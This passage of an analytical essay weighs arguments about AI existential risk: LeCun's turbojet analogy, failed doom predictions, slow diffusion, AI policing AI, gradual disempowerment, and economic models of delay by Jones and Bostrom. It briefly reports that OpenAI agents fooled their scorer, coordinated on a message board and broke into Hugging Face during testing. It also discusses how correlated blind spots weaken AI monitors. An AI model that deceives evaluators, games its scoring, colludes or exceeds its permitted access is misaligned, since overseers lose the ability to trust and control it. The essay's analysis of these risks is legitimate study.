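This arithmetic is illustrative, and nobody knows whether the trend will last five years. A longer time horizon also doesn't make a system proportionally more dangerous. A well-drafted law becomes less outdated than the table suggests, because an auditor in 2028 can examine the models of 2028. But nobody will carry out those audits until then, and the legislators had to decide what auditors should look for when they knew only the systems of 2026.

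### Jet engines and nuclear weapons

Yann LeCun explains in more detail how people would correct mistakes. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he says that superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He expects developers to start with systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot, give them guardrails, see where the guardrails fail, and improve the guardrails as the systems get cleverer. He grants that this won't be simple and that some systems will do unexpected things, but he calls it ridiculous to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

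He compares AI to the turbojet. He says nobody discovered a general principle that makes jet engines safe. Engineers refined the designs for decades, until an airliner with two engines could fly halfway round the world. He adds that manufacturers have no separate department for turbojet safety, because a better engine is a safer engine, and he expects the same of AI.

Aviation does show that people can make a dangerous technology very safe without a theory that guarantees safety, but LeCun leaves out the regulation and crash investigations that helped. Manufacturers have to satisfy regulators before an engine carries passengers, and one test breaks off a fan blade at full speed to see whether the casing holds. Independent investigators examine crashes, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. This system can work only because even the worst crash leaves nearly everyone in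 the world alive, including the people who investigate it. Engines also don't try to fool their inspectors the way OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer in July.

LeCun's comparison also depends on his forecast that human-level AI will take at least a decade and probably much more. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, researchers won't have the decades that engineers had to refine the turbojet.

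Fridman asked LeCun whether nuclear weapons might be a better parallel, since it mattered a great deal who got them first. LeCun disagreed, arguing that AI will progress continuously and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He said that others reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one country will monopolise AI, but it doesn't address how much damage each owner could do. The end of the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, for example, left two countries able to start a nuclear war.

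People have had to learn how to avoid nuclear war from near misses rather than from actual nuclear wars. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI may provide many more near misses than nuclear weapons have, which is a real advantage, but people have to recognise them as warnings. OpenAI didn't recognise the agents' message board as a warning when an employee noticed it in May.

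They also need a way to act on the warning. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the models that anyone can use are at most months behind the best. Many of them are open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. LeCun thinks the greatest danger is a company controlling what everybody reads, so he wants developers to release models openly. Open release does guard against that danger, but it removes one way to undo a mistake.

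The disagreement is sharpest over errors that nobody can undo. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure is r each year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^t

With r at 1%, an invented figure, the chance is about 39% over 50 years. To keep the total below 1%, r would have to stay below about one in 5,000. LeCun could fairly object that r won't stay constant if people learn from smaller failures. If r starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total over 50 years is about 18% instead of 39%, and it hardly rises after that. But more than half of that remaining risk falls in the first ten years, before people have learned much.

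### The dooms that never came

For about a century people have predicted that technology was about to destroy civilisation, and it hasn't. Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on industry and society, tells this history in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He finds little popular fear of this kind before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918, fear of new weapons became widespread, followed by fears of nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. He thinks fear of AI is the latest of these.

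Landau-Taylor describes a common pattern in which some thinkers work out, usually correctly, that a trend would be fatal if it went far enough. Others, using looser assumptions, vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists then drop the caveats. People wait for twenty or thirty years and lose interest, often though nobody has refuted the original argument.

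Landau-Taylor's best example is the bombing of cities. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would be the main cause. Landau-Taylor estimates that about 7% of Europeans died in the Second World War, roughly the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets, and Europe recovered. Baldwin's prediction is unusually good evidence because the bombing he feared took place but didn't have the result he expected.

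The survival of civilisation doesn't test the predictions about fallout or nuclear winter, because they concern what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor also says that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 and from Canadian wildfires in 2017 didn't behave as the nuclear winter models assumed. This is an argument about the physics, though scientists who study nuclear winter still defend the models.

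With pollution and damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, warnings helped to prevent the harm. Landau-Taylor says that ordinary industry could solve the pollution problem, but he also says that most wealthy countries made companies install the remedies during the 1970s. Chemical companies likewise replaced the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, after governments had agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A warning can have the opposite effect if it leads people to prevent what it predicts, and it then looks like a mistake.

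LeCun also cites past fears that proved wrong, such as the belief that passengers wouldn't be able to breathe on a train above 50 kilometres an hour. He recommends the Pessimist Archive, a website that collects newspaper cuttings about such scares. These examples leave out the fears that proved right. Doctors were warning about asbestos dust early in the twentieth century, and factories went on using asbestos for decades.

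Even a long and complete record of survival would be weak evidence about a risk that is small each year. Between 1945 and 2026, 81 years passed without a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers. If the yearly chance of such a war had been 5%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been less than 2%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding war would have been 44%, and with 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, although over a century the first implies about a 10% chance of war and the second about 63%.

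Failed predictions of extinction are also weak evidence that the risk is low, because anyone who looks back will find that their species has survived so far, whether the odds were good or terrible. And, as with Andreessen's appeal to history, no technology in the record could plan.

The failed predictions are still some evidence, because most of them included disasters that many people would have survived. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* led people to expect mass starvation in the 1970s, and activists predicted that rising seas would flood coastal cities by 2015. Neither happened when predicted. Clever and well-informed people have evidently tended to mistake serious problems for the end of the world, and to expect it too soon. That is a good reason to distrust vivid scenarios of AI doom that give dates.

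The list of past scares is a better reason to doubt vivid pictures of doom than to reject the argument behind them. Landau-Taylor acknowledges this, writing that the failure of the vivid pictures "may have little bearing on the abstract case for doom". He also accepts that technology's destructive power keeps growing, and that people are surely closer to a real apocalypse now than in 1918. He advises judging each prediction on its technical merits and insisting on an argument that covers every step. For AI, that still means asking whether developers can control it, which past scares don't settle.

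### How slow diffusion could buy time

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Kapoor and Narayanan made the fullest case that AI will leave time to adjust. (Arvind Narayanan is not the Prakash Narayanan who puts the odds of doom at zero.) Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity, cars and the internet, and they expect its effects to be profound even though they call it "normal".

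In a newsletter guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a long chain of steps between a new AI ability and its effects on society. Developers first create a model with the ability and then turn it into a useful product. People have to learn to use the product, and finally organisations, laws and habits have to change around it. Each step limits how fast the change can happen, and better models don't remove the later limits. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. In a set of slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

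If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, people will have many chances to step in after an AI ability appears and before it changes much. Rapid gains on benchmarks don't count against this, because they predict slow effects even if abilities improve fast. They also have a good reason to prefer quick reactions to detailed forecasts. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026 that they call eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. They point out that few people expected chatbots to contribute to delusions in some users, while many predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025.

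Optimists who promise superintelligence can't simply borrow this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think self-improving AI wouldn't produce it, because the main limits lie outside the machine. In the world Altman describes, where AI speeds up research and robots build more robots, most of the slow steps would be gone, and so would the time to adjust. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that mixing their view with the opposite one may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. They don't claim to know what follows the world they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on an online forum, argues that effects may well arrive gradually "at first", but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

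Kapoor and Narayanan hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in already casts doubt on this premise, because the agents broke in during OpenAI's own testing. Developers could control such tests better, but slow adoption by customers gave no protection against this break-in.

Misuse is a larger exception, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The journalist Thompson (2026) discussed their essay a year after it appeared, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was changing jobs slowly but thought its dangers in hacking and biology were far from normal. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, in their answer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain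 more from each new ability.

Slow adoption can even make this worse, because ordinary organisations stay exposed for longer. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace a vulnerable system. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as most at risk.

Their remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For software, this includes paying people who find and report flaws, and testing public services as thoroughly as technology companies test their own products. For biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures help whether or not an attack involves AI, and don't depend on correct forecasts about AI.

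Governments haven't done nearly enough of this. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record underwhelming and blame it on how many agencies and legislators have to cooperate and how many can block a measure. In his slides, Narayanan is more optimistic about readiness for catastrophic risks, writing that "we have work to do but we're on track". The essay gives more reason to think there is work to do than to think preparation is on track. Slow diffusion gives public bodies an opportunity to prepare, but they are also slow to act.

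### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun also says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that if some AI goes rogue, people will use good AI against it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He thinks that throughout history every advance has brought a countermeasure, and that attacks by bad people will fail because they won't have better technology than good people.

There is evidence for this in computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, including criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan report that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and can test them more thoroughly. The adjustment was rough. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could knock leading websites offline and worms caused billions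 of dollars in damage, but companies could repair the damage and send out a patch.

Defending against a pandemic is harder than starting one, even if both sides have equally good AI. The defender has to detect the disease, develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade billions of people to take it, while the virus spreads by itself. LeCun's argument assumes that equal technology gives equal strength, which is true only where defence is no harder than attack. Screening DNA orders and cleaning indoor air would help the defender, but these measures have to be in place before the attack.

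The AI police also have to be independent of the AI they police. Two monitoring systems that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will both miss the same action only 1% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they share all their blind spots. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, and a company may well use one copy of a model to watch another. Independence isn't enough either, since the OpenAI agents that refused to join July's attack didn't stop the others.

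Finally, the AI systems that police other AI systems have to keep working for people. LeCun expects everyone to have a staff of obedient AI assistants smarter than they are. If attack and defence both happen faster than a person can follow, owners can only trust that their assistants are on the right side. Zuckerberg's plan for people to keep one another in check through their AI systems has the same weakness.

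A balance of power protects those who hold the power. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, partly so that none would gain too much over the others. They kept the balance among themselves, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state. A stable balance among AI systems could be just as bad for people if people had become too weak to influence it.

### Losing control without a takeover

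People could lose power without any attack or rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. People influence these institutions directly as voters and consumers, and less visibly because the institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

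The economy is their clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national income, and pay for labour has stayed close to 60% for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. A company that keeps human workers and human supervision will lose to a rival that hands more over to AI. The law adds to the pressure because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers and have few equivalents for AI. Once workers expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes the change harder to reverse.

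None of this has to feel like a disaster. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an economy grows by 10% a year for 30 years while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Total pay would still rise by about 75%, even though workers would have lost nine tenths of their share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, which they consider more extreme, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible system or defining event. That also makes it hard to say when to raise the alarm.

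One reason to expect people to keep a role, according to Altman, is that they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Some work keeps its value because a person does it. For example, audiences still watch human chess players, even though computers can beat them. But audiences need an income to pay for such work. Zvi thinks a very rich world would probably choose to treat its poorer members well, though he points out that nothing would force it to.

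Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. He finds that nearly all the feedback in the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, makes matters worse. In real societies, he argues, people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organise and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people have to decide to walk through. Jedlička therefore expects AI's path to branch, reverse or break off suddenly.

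Jedlička is right that a slide towards powerlessness without serious opposition would be historically unusual. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but reply that companies which profit from AI will spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion, putting the institutions that might resist under pressure at the same time. Neither side can prove its case in advance. Jedlička's alternative is also a problem for Altman. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could set off a major social conflict, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. Society could then face upheaval even if the technology advances gradually.

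Oil states suggest what can happen when a government no longer depends on its people's work. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same of states that live on taxes from AI. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy. It already had strong parties, unions and courts when it found the oil in 1969, and they decided what to do with the money. If AI follows the same pattern, a gradual arrival would leave time to correct mistakes, but people would have to do so while employers and governments still needed them.

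## Who bears the burden of proof, and what does delay cost?

If people can steer AI only while employers and governments still need them, they will have to act before anyone can prove that superintelligence is dangerous. Many optimists object that anyone who wants to slow a useful technology should first show that it will do harm. They also say that slowing it leads to deaths.

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Marc Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis and complained that the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He objected to taking a "precautionary stance" on that basis.

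Andreessen is right that nobody should accept a claim merely because nobody can disprove it. But if superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to record the result. Researchers can test only the premises behind that prediction, such as whether AI trained to get results will pursue goals that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Andreessen's prediction that people will keep control of AI however capable it becomes is just as hard to test in advance, so both sides are asking people to decide before the decisive evidence exists.

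How much evidence they need depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. The precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C / L

Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because a harmful drug can injure many people before doctors notice. By the same reasoning, a small probability of disaster is enough to justify a precaution against extinction that sacrifices little, such as testing a model before release. A worldwide ban on AI research would sacrifice far more, so it needs a much stronger case.

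### Cowen's agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw their effects. They helped bring about the scientific revolution, but also religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he thinks anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also warns that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than how a future society would hold together. He wants AI development to go ahead, though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

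In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander calls it a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. Killing everyone is only one possibility, and a clever person could list endless others, but the number of possibilities has no bearing on how likely that one is.

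Alexander also considers whether history supplies a base rate. An optimist can say that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none of them wiped out humanity. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, wiping them out each time. His evidence is weaker than he suggests, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of Africa for several hundred thousand years and nobody knows why the first died out. But the record of inventions isn't very comforting either. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It gives the next invention a (0 + 1) / (100 + 2) chance of wiping out humanity, or about 1%, which is a much higher risk of death than most people would accept to board an aeroplane.

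Alexander makes a similar mistake when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That works if the only options are extinction and survival. If the options are extinction, survival without power and a good future, the same reasoning gives each a third, so ignorance alone doesn't justify a low number or a high one. Alexander's own estimate for extinction, 33%, came from thinking about the question and not from this rule.

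Cowen's examples also concern the distant effects of a technology. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* notes that engineers can still predict that a particular nuclear reactor design may melt down. The argument that developers don't know how to control a superintelligence is more like that warning than like a prediction of the Reformation in 1450, which nobody could have made, so Cowen would have to answer it on technical grounds.

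His better argument in the same essay is that people can't choose to keep things as they are. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, that international cooperation wasn't realistic, and that waiting might mean a Chinese superintelligence instead of an American one. If he is right, people can't treat restraint as the safe choice and demand proof only from those who want to go ahead. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he adds that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state. Those are real drawbacks, and they belong in C. But they vary greatly between precautions, so they are a reason to choose precautions carefully rather than to "take the plunge".

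### What prices could reveal

Cowen also thinks people who expect doom should bet on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he advises them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the market crashes. He argues that most paths to catastrophe would include a stage when things were going badly but the owner could still collect. Hardly any of the worriers buy puts, and he suspects that deep down they don't believe the outcome will be that bad.

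The science writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, had given a reason not to bet against the market. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. The bet would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died.

Whether Cowen's advice makes sense depends on how much warning there would be. Suppose there is a 2% chance of doom this year, a 25% chance that doom would be preceded by a crash early enough for people to spend their winnings, and a put that would then pay 20 times its price. The chance of doom adds 10 cents (2% × 25% × 20) to the expected value of each dollar spent on puts. These figures are invented, but puts against a crash usually cost more than they pay back on average, because investors buy them as insurance, and 10 cents might not make up the difference. So someone who fears a sudden end can sensibly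 buy no puts. Cowen's challenge is fairer to people who expect a long and visible slide. Betting directly on extinction is even harder because, as Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* points out, a bet needs an agreed way to settle it.

Share prices aren't much help, because hopes and fears about AI can cancel out. Liron Shapira's answer to Cowen, in the autumn of 2026, was that a "doomer DCF", a valuation of companies that includes the chance of doom, gives shares a price of about 20 times next year's earnings, the same as the actual American market. A simple formula shows how this is possible. If companies pay out everything they earn, investors require a return k, earnings grow at a rate g, and each year carries a chance h that everything ends, then roughly:

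price / earnings = 1 / (k + h − g)

If the required return is 7%, the ratio is 20 whether growth is 2% with no chance of doom or 7% with a 5% chance of doom each year.

Shapira was less confident about interest rates, and headed that part of his discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". The argument comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who set it out in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect what investors know.) They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

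r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that the effect should reach even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

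At the end of 2022 the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They had some evidence that a shorter expected life changes behaviour. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

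If this argument works, it also counts against techno-optimists. Low interest rates are evidence against an AI boom as much as against extinction, so an investor who promises superintelligence within a few years can't cite them as proof that it will be safe.

Market prices probably don't forecast extinction well, though, even if they are excellent guides to next year's inflation. Prices are accurate when somebody can profit by correcting them. An investor who thinks interest rates are too low because the world may end can bet that they will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree with him before the world ends. He would do better to spend his savings, and one person's spending doesn't move the bond market. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by the same three economists, adds that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether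 the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI will bring new goods, such as treatments that restore youth, people might save more now to buy them later. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a model in which people compete to own future AI labour and rates rise. In his later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca advises caution about treating bond yields as a forecast of AI.

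### Precaution

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues for precaution in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). His main point is that companies are racing towards AGI and superintelligence although nobody knows how to make such systems behave as their developers intend. He accepts that advanced AI could bring extraordinary benefits, but he thinks doubling people's life expectancy would not be worth a serious risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. He would accept finding a cure for cancer a little later so that people could first learn how to control AI.

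Critics of precaution reply that it can block anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is also risky. For example, Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more people died because they couldn't afford enough heating than died from the accident.

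Sunstein's objection is decisive against a rule that any conceivable catastrophe is reason enough to stop. Bengio compares what people would gain by developing AI quickly with what they might lose, so he doesn't rely on that rule. But he still needs to estimate how much people would lose by going slowly, which optimists believe is an enormous amount.

### The lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, more people would die in each year of delay than died in the First World War. This is the optimists' strongest moral argument, and they can make it without denying that AI is dangerous.

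It does require them to compare two losses. There are some 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, and that a year's delay would lower the chance of extinction by Δp. The delay saves as many lives as it costs when:

Δp = 62 million / 8.2 billion = 0.76%

So a year of delay saves as many lives as it loses, on average, if safety research during that year cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.24%. The threshold falls as the risk rises, because more of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a 50% risk it is about 0.38 points.

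Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is zero will see no point in waiting. For someone who puts it at 25% and expects research to remove a twentieth of it each year, the first year of waiting would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points, well above the threshold. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires estimates of the risk and of how quickly people can reduce it, as well as the number of deaths.

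The threshold also depends on what superintelligence is supposed to achieve and whose lives count. The table below gives illustrative calculations based on Nick Bostrom's estimate that the average person has about 40 years left to live.

| What superintelligence does, and what counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends all death; lives now | 62 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.76 points |
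| Prevents a tenth of deaths; lives now | 6.2 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.08 points |
| Gives everyone ten more years; life-years | 0.62 billion years | 410 billion years | 0.15 points |
| Gives everyone 1,400 years; life-years | 87 billion years | 11,500 billion years | 0.76 points |
| Ends all death; lives now and 100 billion future people | 62 million lives | 108 billion lives | 0.06 points |

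If AI brings ordinary medical progress, counting life-years weakens the argument for speed, because most people who die in a given year are old and would gain relatively little time. If AI brings extremely long lives, counting life-years hardly weakens the argument, since an 80-year-old would have almost as much to gain as a child.

How long to delay depends most on how much weight future generations get. Delay doesn't stop them from being born, but extinction does, so anyone who gives their lives full weight should wait a long time for even a small improvement in safety. The wait still has a limit, because humanity might die out from some other cause in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment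 risk* (2021) is about this trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

In all of these calculations, delaying superintelligence delays every medical benefit of AI. But less powerful AI already helps researchers predict the shapes of proteins and look for drugs, and people could keep using it during a delay. The more lives such systems can save, the fewer would be lost by waiting for superintelligence.

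### Jones on growth and extinction

Optimists promise wealth as well as health, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk that wealth would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises consumption by a rate g for each year that people use it, but carries a chance δ of ending humanity in each of those years. People should keep using it until consumption reaches the level c* at which:

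v(c*) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The function u(c) is how good a year of life is at consumption c, and u′(c) is how much a little more consumption adds to that. In the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and another dollar means less to them, so eventually further growth isn't worth the risk.

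The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. He assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, a figure he calls "completely made up". On those assumptions, the AI is worth using until v reaches 10.

- If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three.
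- If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and they have taken a 4% risk.
- If γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years and a 2% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ falls to 5. This is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on in any of the three cases.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

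| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how good wealth can make a year of life. Halving the death rate justifies a far larger gamble, because longer lives, Jones explains, are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction and so don't lose value in the same way. An optimist defending a substantial risk should therefore talk about curing disease far more than about the "material utopia" that Andreessen promised.

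In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk rises because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean that more people are alive at any one time. Readers who don't think a larger population is better in itself can reject that result and still accept the rest of the model.

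Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), an extension of the model. He later found an error in the code for his table of optimal pauses, and in the corrected version, some pause is best in cases where the original showed none. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares a wide range of scenarios, also finds the results extremely sensitive to attitudes to risk, but concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety even on assumptions that favour taking chances.

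Jones's own figures suggest why. He values an American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. Jones's source list for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, includes a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Such spending would be valuable whether or not anyone slows AI down.

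### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom helped persuade people to take the risks of superintelligence seriously. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

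His simplest calculation considers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

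The 97% figure depends on treating a life 35 times as long as 35 times as good. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He allows for this with a mild adjustment from health economics, which makes the longer life about 14 times as good and lowers the highest acceptable risk to 93%. Someone who thought the longer life only 1.4 times as good would accept a risk of at most about 30%.

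Bostrom's main question is how long to wait if research keeps making AI safer. Let p₀ be the initial risk of extinction and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. The best delay is then:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), the point at which another year of research would save no more lives than would be lost by waiting. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate speed, because a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and useless if it is very slow.

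Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at one in 40 to match the 40 years that people have left on average. That would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. This mistake overstates the harm of waiting, at least for short delays. The last column below shows his calculation with the actual death rate of 0.76%.

| Initial risk | Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the actual rate |
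|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | a hundredth | none | 25 years |

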